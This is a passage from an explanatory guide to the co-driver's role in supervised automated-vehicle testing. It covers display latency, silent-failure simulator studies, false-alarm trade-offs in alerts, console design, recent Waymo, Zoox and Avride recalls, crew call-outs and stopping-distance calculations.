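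An age indicator can mislead if it counts from the wrong moment. In one accident the NTSB investigated, a pilot flew into a growing rain shower, though his weather display probably showed him clear of it. Each of the last three radar images would have been labeled one minute old when it arrived, but the weather in them was about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association explains that the display counted the age from when the provider assembled the image, after the radar had scanned the sky and sent in its data.

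The same mistake is possible in a car on a smaller scale. If a lidar is not set up to supply time stamps, Autoware uses the time it received the points, so the calculated age leaves out any earlier delay. A simple way to check the whole chain is to film the console and a person stepping in front of the lidar in the same shot, then count the frames until the movement appears on the screen. This works even if the sensor and laptop clocks disagree, which would make any calculated age wrong.

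### Testing displays during silent failures

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared displays of objects with displays of plans in a driving simulator where the automation failed without warning. The simulated car had a Level 2 system, so the participants were ordinary supervising drivers rather than safety drivers.

The 48 participants were 23 to 42 years old, had held a licence for at least two years and were familiar with driver-assistance technology. Four groups of 12 each used a different display, and half of each group drove at night. The displays were overlays on the road view, as on an augmented-reality windscreen. Everyone faced the same six failures, in varying order. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, and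 the driver had to anticipate it from the surroundings.

During a failure, the overlay left out the box around the hazard, drew the planned path straight through the hazard, or did both, and there was no alarm. The hazard or the clue to it was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. A takeover counted once the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The simulator then paused, and the driver filled in questionnaires on trust, perceived safety and situation awareness (perceiving what is present, understanding it and predicting what will happen next).

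| Display | What drivers saw | Situation awareness, against no overlay | Trust, against no overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The road only | – | – |
| Objects | Coloured boxes and labels | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Plan | Path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded stopping zone | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Objects and plan | Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

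Situation awareness averaged 5.2 (scores from 2.3 to 7), and trust averaged 45.7 (scores from 0 to 91). Drivers who saw only the objects rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than those who saw both the objects and the plan.

Display type had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Light and the type of hazard mattered much more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and about a second later when the hazard was hidden. These differences are large because the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. About 85% of the recorded events ended in a takeover, but the results cover only 218 of the 288 events expected from 48 drivers with six failures each.

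Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by raising situation awareness. Their statistical model supports this for takeover success with all three overlays, but for takeover timing only with the object display. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian has good reason to feel that they were aware of the situation, so success may also have raised the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers.

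An objective test would be more convincing. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used one in a flight simulation for *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. They stopped the task at unpredictable moments, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about the present state, its meaning and what would happen next. The same method would work for a console, at least in a simulator, where experimenters can stop the traffic.

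The study found no direct effect of display type, but this is weak evidence that displays make no difference, because by the researchers' own calculation the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The paper also contradicts itself on night driving. Its discussion reports that drivers had higher awareness in the dark, but in its results their awareness was 0.25 points lower. Brain and muscle recordings added little to the main question. Drivers with higher awareness showed patterns of brain activity associated with attention, but models in which the brain and muscle signals mediated the effect of display type on takeover did not fit the data.

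The trust results are the most important for a test crew. Showing the plan raised trust but did not significantly improve awareness over having no overlay, and drivers gave these ratings right after the automation had failed. If people check a system less as they trust it more, a plan display could make a silent failure harder to catch. The study did not measure checking, so this is only a plausible danger. However, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures.

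Neither result transfers directly to a co-driver's laptop. Drivers looking through the windscreen could see that a pedestrian had no box, whereas a co-driver with a laptop has to find the same place in two separate views. The drivers could also brake as soon as they saw the problem, while a co-driver has to tell somebody. They had practised one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, so they were probably much readier for one than a crew on an uneventful drive.

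### Alerts when hazards are rare

The console could sound an alert in case the co-driver misses an error on the screen. How well this works depends on how rare the errors are.

In signal detection theory, alerting to a hazard is a hit, failing to alert to one is a miss, and alerting when there is no hazard is a false alarm. Most alerting systems calculate a score, such as the estimated risk of a collision, and alert when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. Increasing hits without increasing false alarms requires a better sensor or better software.

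Take an alert that catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe moments, on a drive with one hazard in 10,000 moments. On average, the outcomes are:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (1 moment) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No hazard (9,999 moments) | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |

The share of alerts that are true is 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%. A perfect hit rate would barely change that share. For half the alerts to be true, false alarms would have to be about a hundred times rarer. If a moment is one second, the drive lasts 2 hours 47 minutes and the crew hears a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

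Real alarms do worse than a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports a test of an alarm meant to predict disengagements in recordings of everyday driving. At a strict threshold, the alarm went off in 2.3% of the ordinary stretches and detected 102 of 308 disengagements (33%), but it gave at least one second's notice for only 61 of them. A looser threshold detected 57% of disengagements but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 10%.

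Nearly four in five alerts at the strict setting were true, but that share was high only because the sample contained about one disengagement for every four ordinary stretches. If just one stretch in 10,000 led to a disengagement, only about one alert in 700 would be true at the same setting. A supplier's accuracy figures can mislead in the same way if they come from a test set full of hazards.

Uber introduced action suppression in response to the same trade-off in automatic braking. A false console alert is less harmful than unnecessary hard braking, so a developer may be tempted to set the alert threshold too low.

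### How people respond to false alarms

False alarms and misses should affect a crew's behaviour differently. A co-driver who hears many false alarms has reason to respond slowly to alerts or ignore them (the cry-wolf effect). Misses make silence less reassuring, so the co-driver has reason to watch more closely. On this reasoning, a console that seldom misses but often gives false alarms could lead a co-driver to ignore alerts and also to watch little when there are none.

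The evidence on trust is less clear. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites earlier research in which both false alarms and missed requests reduced trust. The experimenters used this finding to create different levels of trust among drivers who had to take over eight times. One group received only correct requests. For a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and for a third, the system issued no request in four of the eight cases.

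*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) varied the timing of the false alarm instead. In one simulated drive it came before the first real incident, and in another it came after three correct alarms. Comparing the two drives can separate the effect of a bad first impression from that of a later error.

In these experiments, at most half the alerts were false. The crew's experience would be very different on a road where 99% are false, so a developer should not assume that responses measured at 50% will hold there.

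A developer could directly measure how co-drivers respond to alerts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an open-source platform that does this for security analysts, who decide whether to escalate alerts about suspicious logins and have their decisions compared with the right answers. A similar exercise for co-drivers could replay recorded alerts at different false-alarm rates and count how many true ones they still called out. This would show the false-alarm rate at which the crew became less reliable than the software at detecting problems.

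One way to address this problem is to grade the alerts using two or more thresholds, with a mild signal for a possible hazard and a strong one for a probable hazard. For the disengagement alarm above, a console could change the colour of a marker at the looser threshold and sound a tone at the stricter one. The tone would interrupt ordinary driving less than a quarter as often as it would at the looser threshold, and the screen would still give some sign of 57% of disengagements. However, the co-driver may not notice the silent colour change, so grading is more likely to reduce annoyance than to improve detection.

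An alert's grade should reflect how likely the hazard is as well as how serious. Levels such as "warning" and "error" in ROS diagnostics express the severity of a fault but not the probability that the alert is true.

The software can tell with near certainty that the mode has changed, that autonomous mode has become unavailable, or that data has stopped arriving, so these events hardly need a threshold. Few of these alerts will be false and the crew may have to act at once, so a sound is justified. A stopped recording can be detected just as reliably but can usually wait, so a visual sign should be enough. Uncertain events, such as a label that keeps changing, are better shown on the screen without a sound unless they affect an object near the planned path.

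Dreamview has a "Co-Driver" switch that detects disengagements automatically and opens a window for the co-driver to record the event. This makes logging easier, but the co-driver may start typing just when the safety driver has taken over and may need help watching the road. The console could avoid this by letting the co-driver save the time with a single key press and fill in the form later.

### Laying out the screen

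The most direct evidence on clutter comes from the study of silent failures, in which drivers had higher awareness when shown objects alone than when shown objects and the plan together. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display overloaded them. The effect may be smaller on a laptop, which cannot cover up the road as a windscreen overlay can, but it is still a good reason to start with a few elements and add others only if they prove useful.

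Clutter also lengthens glances at the console. At 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m during a two-second glance. Dreamview shows three values as text for every object, so a street with 20 objects puts 60 numbers on the screen, too many to take in at a glance. Position, shape and movement are quicker to compare with the road than numbers are. Exact speeds and tracking IDs can stay hidden until the co-driver selects an object or an engineer replays the drive.

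Each colour needs one meaning across the whole console, but existing tools use colours differently. In the RViz panel described in Autoware's *tier4_control_mode_rviz_plugin*, green means autonomous, red means manual and orange means disengaged. In Dreamview, green is the planned path and red is the route. In the simulator study, red boxes marked vehicles and obstacles. A crew using two of these tools side by side would see red used for unrelated things.

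A more serious flaw is that the RViz panel uses dark grey for four conditions: no command, not ready, automated steering only and automated speed control only. In the last two, the software controls either steering or speed and a person has to control the other, so the crew must not mistake these conditions for a system that is switched off. Words or symbols beside the colour would help, and people who can't tell red from green need them anyway.

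A dim screen helps at night because eyes take minutes to adapt fully to darkness and quickly lose much of that adaptation in bright light. Someone who looks up from a white laptop display will find it harder to see an unlit pedestrian. The screen can also reflect in the windscreen and distract the safety driver. A dark background and low brightness reduce both problems, but warnings must remain legible, and a crew can check this only in the car after dark. The simulator study tested night scenes but used a projected road view, so it offers little guidance on glare.

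The evidence for sound is better. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) reviews experiments on requests for a driver to take over. In one comparison of sound, light and vibration, the combination of all three worked best and a visual signal alone worked worst. A co-driver who is looking at the road will miss a visual alert, so anything that can't wait needs a sound or a vibration. Signals that used more channels also seemed more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying. The console can therefore grade its alerts by using one channel for information and several for danger.

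Pandey's own experiment used vibration to describe the traffic to people playing a game while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Those who received the cues answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often. Both results are good for a passenger, but the second is a concern for a co-driver, whose job includes watching the road for things the software has missed and so cannot give cues about.

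In a shared cabin, the safety driver hears every console tone too. Pandey recommends a single channel for informative cues, partly so drivers don't mistake them for a request to take over. Two-person crews have the same problem, so a tone meant for the co-driver should sound nothing like the one that signals the safety driver to take the wheel, or should go to an earpiece.

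## What the co-driver should watch for

The co-driver's job is to compare the road, the system's picture of the road, and the plan the system has made from that picture, and to notice when they don't match. This is a clearer instruction than "look for anything odd" because each comparison has a yes-or-no answer. For example, the co-driver can check whether a cyclist on the road appears on the screen and whether the planned path leaves room for her.

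For immediate safety, the comparison that counts is between the road and the plan. If the path is safe given what is really out there, a wrong label does no harm for now. Checking the picture as well can still give an earlier warning, and it helps engineers tell a perception error from a planning error. The right response depends on the combination:

| Road and picture | Plan | Example | Response |
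|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Safe | Cyclist on both, path leaves room | Carry on |
| Agree | Unsafe | Flooded lane on both, path runs through it | Call out the plan; the safety driver takes over unless it changes in good time |
| Object missing or wrong on screen | Unsafe | Pedestrian in the lane, no marker, path straight ahead | Warn at once; the safety driver takes over |
| Object missing or wrong on screen | Safe | Parked van labelled "unknown", path clears it | Tag it and keep watching |
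| Object on screen, nothing visible outside | Car brakes or swerves | Marker in an apparently empty lane | Look again; the safety driver checks behind and decides whether to override |
| Nobody can tell, because something blocks the view | No allowance for what may be hidden | Crossing behind a parked van | Call it early; the safety driver prepares to brake |

When the display conflicts with what the crew can see on the road, they should normally trust what they see. Darkness is an exception, because a marker where nothing is visible may be a person the crew has not seen yet.

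### A working list

Each of these problems has a sign on the screen and a sign on the road, and either can come first.

| Problem | On the screen | On the road | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected object | Empty space, often with the planned path running through it | A person, vehicle, chain or piece of debris in that space | The ADS will not slow or steer for it |
| Flickering class or track | Label or tracking ID keeps changing, or the marker comes and goes | One object, moving steadily | The predicted path may be wrong, as in Tempe |
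| Planned path crosses an object | Path overlaps a marker or its predicted path | Car moves towards an occupied lane, or fails to slow | A collision may be seconds away |
| Wrong traffic-light state | Green, or no signal at all | Red light, dead signal, or an officer directing traffic | The car may enter the junction against other traffic |
| Position drift | Lidar points no longer line up with mapped kerbs and walls | Car runs close to one line or stops in the wrong place | The ADS may look for lanes, lights and crossings in the wrong places |
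| Stale or missing sensor | Data age climbs, or one sector stays empty or frozen | Traffic moves where the picture does not | A dead sector can look like a clear road |
| Unnoticed mode change | Mode differs from the last one the crew called | Car coasts, or the wheel resists the driver | Each crew member may think something else is driving |
| Approaching ODD limit | Edge of the mapped area or a weather warning, but often nothing | Heavy rain, standing water, smoke, roadworks, dusk | The ADS may carry on in conditions it cannot handle |
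| Braking for nothing | A stop marker or predicted collision with no counterpart outside | Hard braking in a clear lane | Whoever is behind may hit the car |

The co-driver should warn the driver immediately if the planned path crosses an object or if the system fails to detect an object in the lane. Less urgent problems, such as a flickering label on a distant parked car, only need a tag.

Some signs have more than one possible cause. A car may cross a lane line because its position estimate is wrong, or because its plan is bad even though the estimate is right. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles, including test cars with drivers, because they crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. A co-driver can often tell which cause is responsible by checking the map view. If the map shows the car centred in the lane while its wheels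 are on the line, the position estimate has drifted. If the map also shows the car over the line, the estimate is probably right and the fault is in the plan or the steering.

### Failures from recent recalls

A developer that finds a safety defect in its software files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and usually fixes the defect with an update. The reports are the companies' own accounts, and many of the cars in them had nobody on board. They are good evidence of what current systems get wrong, but they can't show how often a co-driver would have caught the errors.

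On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Seeing the water on the screen and feeling the car slow would have reassured a co-driver that it was about to stop. The warning sign would have been a planned path that continued through the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD with weather controls and map changes. A test crew can similarly agree before a wet drive to end automated driving if there is standing water across the lane.

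**School buses.** In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car out of the way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature responsible was already in the software, but the behaviour appeared only after an August release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. A co-driver should therefore watch the plan until the reason for a stop has gone, and should recheck manoeuvres that used to go well after each update.

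Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fix, according to CNA's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A crew should keep watching for a problem for some time after it is listed as fixed in the release notes.

Moving off is also risky when somebody is right beside the car. In San Francisco in May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*. A co-driver can check the ground beside the car through the side window.

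In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave other freeway hazards priority over them, or both. A console might show every cone correctly and still show the lane behind them as open, so the co-driver has to check where the planned path goes as well as whether the console shows the cones.

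Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem came back. California barred its cars from freeways in November after three entered closed work zones in Burlingame. Another had tried to get around a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

Waymo filed a separate recall that month over manual traffic control by police officers and others. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times, 2026). When an officer is directing traffic, the co-driver can't rely on the traffic-light state on the console to determine who may go, even if it is correct. The co-driver should watch the officer and check that the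 plan still follows the officer's last instruction.

**Smoke and emergency scenes.** On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and later reversed with remote guidance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that might not detect heavy smoke. In a letter to developers the next month, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of driverless cars failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A crew that sees flashing lights ahead has good reason to switch to manual driving without waiting to see whether the console shows that the system has recognised them.

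**Low and thin objects.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034*, on Waymo's recall over chains, gates and similar barriers, lists nine collisions between February and December 2024 in addition to those NHTSA was already examining. Crews can miss such objects too. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) analysed crashes reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025. In 31 of them, a car with a safety driver ran into something ahead while the ADS was engaged or after the driver had deliberately switched it off. The ADS was still engaged at impact in 21 of these crashes. Fourteen of those cars hit a stationary or miscellaneous object, a group that includes debris, chains and speed bumps, and the other seven hit a pedestrian, an animal or a parked vehicle. Some of these impacts were probably trivial, and the counts don't show whether anyone had seen the object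 coming.

**Moving into an occupied lane.** Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, is the closest case to a test crew's situation. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after sixteen crashes, all with an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped vehicles and struck stationary objects. According to Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, one of those objects was a Dumpster, and only one report mentioned an operator trying to intervene. The other operators may have tried without anyone recording it.

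In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride explains that the car could veer or merge towards a neighbouring vehicle with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision, whether or not the indicator was on. The ADS could make these inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", so a confidence score on a console might have increased the danger. Avride restricted lane changes and later added a collision warning for the operator. A co-driver should check the next lane as soon as the plan shows a lane change, before the car starts to move, though an abrupt swerve may leave no time for this.

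**Hard braking.** NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) linked unnecessary braking by Zoox vehicles to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. In one, in Las Vegas in April 2024, a test car with a safety driver braked too hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind, according to a recall chronology on file with NHTSA.

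"Braking for nothing" is slightly misleading here, since the cyclist was real. In such a case, the console may mark the cyclist's position correctly but show a predicted path that cuts across the car's, while the actual cyclist rides straight on. The danger is that a following vehicle will hit the car when it brakes, so the crew needs to know who is behind before that happens.

### Dividing attention between screen and road

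TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, had two people share the task of comparing the system's output with the road. *Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020) describes a software technician in the right-hand seat, head down over a laptop, who called out what the system was detecting and how it was reacting. The safety driver watched the road and mirrors and confirmed each item without having to read a screen.

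This arrangement works well for objects that the software has detected. If the software misses a pedestrian, the co-driver has nothing to call out, and the driver has to notice the missing call-out. The main objection to the co-driver's job is therefore that a person watching the screen sees only what the software has detected.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 gives the objection some support. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) does not explain the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether poor images were the cause, but a co-driver in the car could have looked at the bus directly.

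A co-driver who only watches the screen can't tell when an object is missing from it, but can still see the car's plan, which the safety driver can't see by looking outside. The best way to catch missing objects is to look outside first, pick out whatever could enter the car's path, and then check that each of those things is on the screen. A co-driver who starts with the screen will mostly confirm what the software has already found. The safety driver can help by calling out objects, such as "Pedestrian right", and the co-driver can answer "On screen" or "Not on screen".

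This order is based on reasoning, but a developer could test it cheaply. On a closed track, an engineer could remove one object from the display and count how often co-drivers noticed it was missing, both when they habitually checked the road first and when they did not.

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) provides some evidence on how experts watch the road while automation drives. Eight Dutch driving assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road. They described their thoughts aloud while a hidden driver imitated an automated system in traffic jams. The assessors kept scanning the neighbouring lanes, checked the mirrors and kept track of the free space they could move into. They also took control 43 times without a request from the system.

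Some of those takeovers happened because experimenters let a situation develop before issuing a request, and talking aloud may have kept the assessors alert. The assessors were also supervising as drivers, at low speed. The study supports continuous scanning, but it doesn't establish what share of the time a co-driver should spend on the screen.

A workable rule is to keep glances at the screen short. The co-driver should look up when the plan changes, when a marker near the path appears or vanishes, when the car brakes or steers unexpectedly, and whenever the safety driver speaks or takes over. In the last few seconds before a possible conflict, the co-driver should watch the road, because the display lags slightly and there is hardly time to use it. Typing and fault-finding can wait until the car has stopped.

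The co-driver should check crossings, merges, bus stops, roadworks and any spot where the software has struggled before the car reaches them, as well as schools at the start and end of the day. In January 2026, a Waymo car with no operator aboard struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the time and place. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby. Until the child appeared, a co-driver comparing the screen with the road might have found no disagreement, but the surroundings were already a reason for caution.

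TuSimple's crews used local knowledge of this kind. FreightWaves' *‘That guy was nuts!’* describes a partly hidden petrol station driveway near the company's base, where drivers often pulled out in front of trucks, and a stretch of road with many pedestrians, where the trucks slowed to 35 mph. Park said the company generally stopped the test if someone nearby was driving badly.

### Call-outs

TuSimple's technicians said "left corner pocket" to mean that the system had detected a vehicle at the truck's left rear corner, and the driver would check the mirror to confirm it. Park writes that either the technician or the driver could end automated driving by saying "disengage", and the driver then took control.

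Chuck Price, then the company's chief product officer, also told Park that the technician gave the driver only recommendations, not orders. The two rules partly conflict, because a word that obliges the driver to take over is in practice an order. A crew should settle this before setting off, most simply by making "disengage" the one binding word and treating everything else the co-driver says as information.

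In 2017, some of the technicians alarmed the drivers by shouting repeatedly when their displays showed that the truck was about to change lanes. FreightWaves reports that TuSimple gave these announcements to an automated voice, which used phrases such as "Left change" and "Speed limit changing to 25". "Left bias" and "Right bias" meant that the truck was reacting to another vehicle drifting towards it. The voice originally said "swerve", but Price disliked the word.

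A recorded voice stays calm and doesn't get tired, but it would announce "Intersection clear" even if the system had missed a cyclist. Automated announcements are therefore best suited to planned manoeuvres and mode changes. Only a person who has looked outside should say that the road is clear.

The most useful call-outs name the object, its place and the problem, in that order, as in "Cyclist right, not on screen." If the co-driver only has time for the first two words, the driver still knows where to look. "Watch out" takes about as long to say but doesn't tell the driver where to look. A co-driver who sees an imminent collision should say "disengage" immediately, because describing the problem takes time.

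Park compares the conversation in the cab with an airliner's flight deck, where one pilot flies and the other, known as the pilot monitoring, calls out altitude, heading and speed. The co-driver can borrow that role's standard phrases and spoken confirmations, along with the expectation that the person who isn't at the controls will speak up.

A co-driver's position differs from a monitoring pilot's in two ways. The monitoring pilot is a qualified pilot with a full set of controls and can take over the flying, whereas a co-driver usually has neither the controls nor the authority to take over. The monitoring pilot can also compare many readings with values the crew agreed in advance, such as a target speed or an assigned altitude, and so knows when to speak up. A co-driver has few such values and must often judge whether a gap or a flickering label is bad enough to mention. Developers could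 set some limits of their own, such as having the co-driver call out whenever the plan shows no slowing 100 m before a crossing with a blocked view.

### Twenty seconds to a crossing

Suppose a test car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) in a country that drives on the right. A marked crossing is 200 m ahead, so at a steady speed the car will reach it in 20 seconds. A van is parked on the right just before the crossing, and a woman on the pavement is walking towards the crossing.

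With 20 seconds to go, the co-driver looks at the road and says, "Crossing ahead. Van right, pedestrian right." The safety driver answers "Seen" and moves a foot over the brake. The co-driver glances down, finds the crossing, the van and the pedestrian on the console, and says, "All on screen."

At 15 seconds, the woman walks behind the van and her marker disappears. "Pedestrian lost behind van," says the co-driver. "Still there," says the driver, who has not seen her come out. The crew now knows she is behind the van, but the console no longer shows her.

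Ten seconds before the crossing, the car is 100 m away and the planned path runs over the crossing at a steady speed. The co-driver says, "No slowing planned," and the driver replies, "Ready." The ADS still has plenty of room to brake, so it has not necessarily made a mistake. At six seconds the co-driver checks the display once more, says, "Still no slowing," and from then on watches the road.

At four seconds, 40 m remain. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 25 m from this speed, and one second of reaction time would add 10 m. The driver decides not to wait any longer, says "Taking over" and brakes. A tone confirms that the car is in manual mode, so the co-driver doesn't have to look down to check.

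Three seconds later the car has slowed to 14 km/h and is 19 m from the crossing. One second after that, the woman steps out from behind the van. The car is 15 m from her, but at its original speed it would have just reached the crossing. "Pedestrian crossing," says the co-driver. "Stopping," says the driver. The car needs about 4 m to stop.

The driver and co-driver both look for anyone following the pedestrian before the car moves off. The co-driver presses the tag key once and adds a note at the next stop: "No slowing for crossing after pedestrian marker disappeared behind van." An engineer can then use the tag and note to check whether the software had dropped the pedestrian's track or had kept it but not planned to slow.

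## Intervention: who acts, and how much time there is

At the crossing, the co-driver gave the warnings and the safety driver braked. This is the normal arrangement in a two-person crew, but automated driving can also end in other ways.

| Event | Who decides | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Call-out | The co-driver decides to speak, the safety driver whether to act | Carries on under the ADS until the driver does something |
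| Takeover | The safety driver | Follows the driver's steering and pedals |
| Stop command from the passenger seat | The co-driver or a lone monitor | Brakes in its lane or pulls over, depending on the control |
| System-initiated disengagement | The software | Leaves the driving to the safety driver or brakes by itself, depending on the design and the fault |

Only the takeover and the stop command are interventions in the strict sense, because in both a person directly changes what the vehicle does. A call-out has no effect if the driver doesn't hear it, doesn't understand it or disagrees with it.

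Tesla has built both kinds of stop command. In its Austin robotaxis, the monitor's touchscreen had a "Stop in Lane" button. The Cybercab has a rider button between the dome lights. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, pressing it requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support.

Stopping in the lane is quicker and requires less of the software, but it leaves a stationary car in traffic. To pull over, the ADS has to keep driving while it finds a safe place and steers there. That works if a passenger feels ill, but it is a poor response to a pedestrian ahead or to a fault in the software that would have to do the steering. A co-driver needs to know before the trip whether the button stops the car in its lane or makes it pull over.

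When the system disengages itself, the crew can't choose the timing. One Zoox employee said the entire system sometimes shut down and the car braked extremely abruptly, even at high speed, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The software can also stop the car without disengaging. When uneven pavement punctured a Tesla robotaxi's rear tyre in Austin, the ADS slowed and began to pull over, and the flat tyre hit a kerb at 17 mph. The ADS was still driving at that point, so a safety driver who thought it had disengaged could have ended up steering against it. This is why AVSC wants test drivers trained to recognise whether the ADS is engaged.

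### Adding up the seconds

When a co-driver spots a hazard, the car covers ground during five steps: the co-driver notices, decides and speaks, the driver reacts, and the car slows down. The total stopping distance is

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the combined human delay and *a* the deceleration. The table uses a delay of 2.7 seconds and firm braking at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²). The individual delays are illustrative.

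| Step | Time | Distance at 30 mph (48 km/h) | Distance at 45 mph (72 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-driver notices | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 10.1 m |
| Co-driver decides | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 10.1 m |
| Co-driver speaks | 0.7 s | 9.4 m | 14.1 m |
| Driver reacts | 1.0 s | 13.4 m | 20.1 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 2.0 s or 2.9 s | 13.1 m | 29.5 m |
| **Total** | | **49 m** | **84 m** |

The time people take to respond accounts for most of the stopping distance at both speeds. At 30 mph the car travels 36 m before the brakes come on and only 13 m afterwards, so a shorter call-out or a driver whose foot is already over the pedal can save more distance than better brakes. Braking matters more as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and it is longer still on a wet road.

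Only some of these steps have been measured, and the measurements fit this situation poorly. *Two For The Road* (Large, Harvey and colleagues) studied 17 pairs of drivers and passengers who knew each other, on three trips in a simulated Level 3 car. To take back control, the driver gave a voice command that started a ten-second countdown. On the first trip, drivers touched a pedal an average of 2.1 seconds after the handover. All of them pressed the accelerator, so this was a routine return to driving, not an emergency response. If a safety driver took 2.1 seconds to react, the totals would rise to 64 m and 106 m.

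In the Tempe crash, Vasquez began to steer within about a second of looking up. That is consistent with the one second allowed above, but it is a single case, and she was reacting to what she saw, not to a spoken warning. A developer could get better figures by having its own crews respond to staged hazards on a closed track and timing each step from the cabin video.

### Which hazards leave enough time

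A car travels 49 m in 3.7 seconds at a steady 30 mph, and 84 m in 4.2 seconds at a steady 45 mph. If the hazard first appears closer than these distances, the driver can't stop in time after a warning from the co-driver on these assumptions, but may still be able to steer round it.

If the whole sequence starts half a second late at 45 mph, the car hits the obstacle at about 26 mph, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. At 30 mph, the same delay leads to an impact at about 21 mph.

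A safety driver who is watching the road needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard, half a second to notice it and one second to react, which gives stopping distances of 33 m and 60 m. Going through the co-driver takes 1.2 seconds longer, so a warning saves time only if the co-driver notices the hazard more than 1.2 seconds before the driver would have.

That is realistic for hazards that develop over several seconds, especially if the console gives an early sign, such as a planned path into a closed lane, standing water with no stop planned, or a wrongly labelled pedestrian approaching the road. It is rarely realistic for sudden hazards. In September 2025, a dog ran into a junction in front of a Tesla robotaxi travelling at 27 mph. The ADS slowed and steered left but still hit the dog. By the time a co-driver had said "dog right", the driver could have done little. The sudden swerves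 in the Avride crashes leave even less time, because the hazard is the car's own movement.

A co-driver can still help with sudden hazards before they appear. Saying "School ahead" may get the driver's foot over the brake, even though there is nothing specific to brake for yet. If that halves the driver's reaction time, it shortens the stopping distance by about 7 m at 30 mph and 10 m at 45 mph.

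### Stop controls in the passenger seat

A stop control skips two steps, the call-out and the driver's reaction. How much this helps depends on how hard the car then brakes. Suppose a monitor with a finger already on the button needs 1.3 seconds to notice, decide and press:

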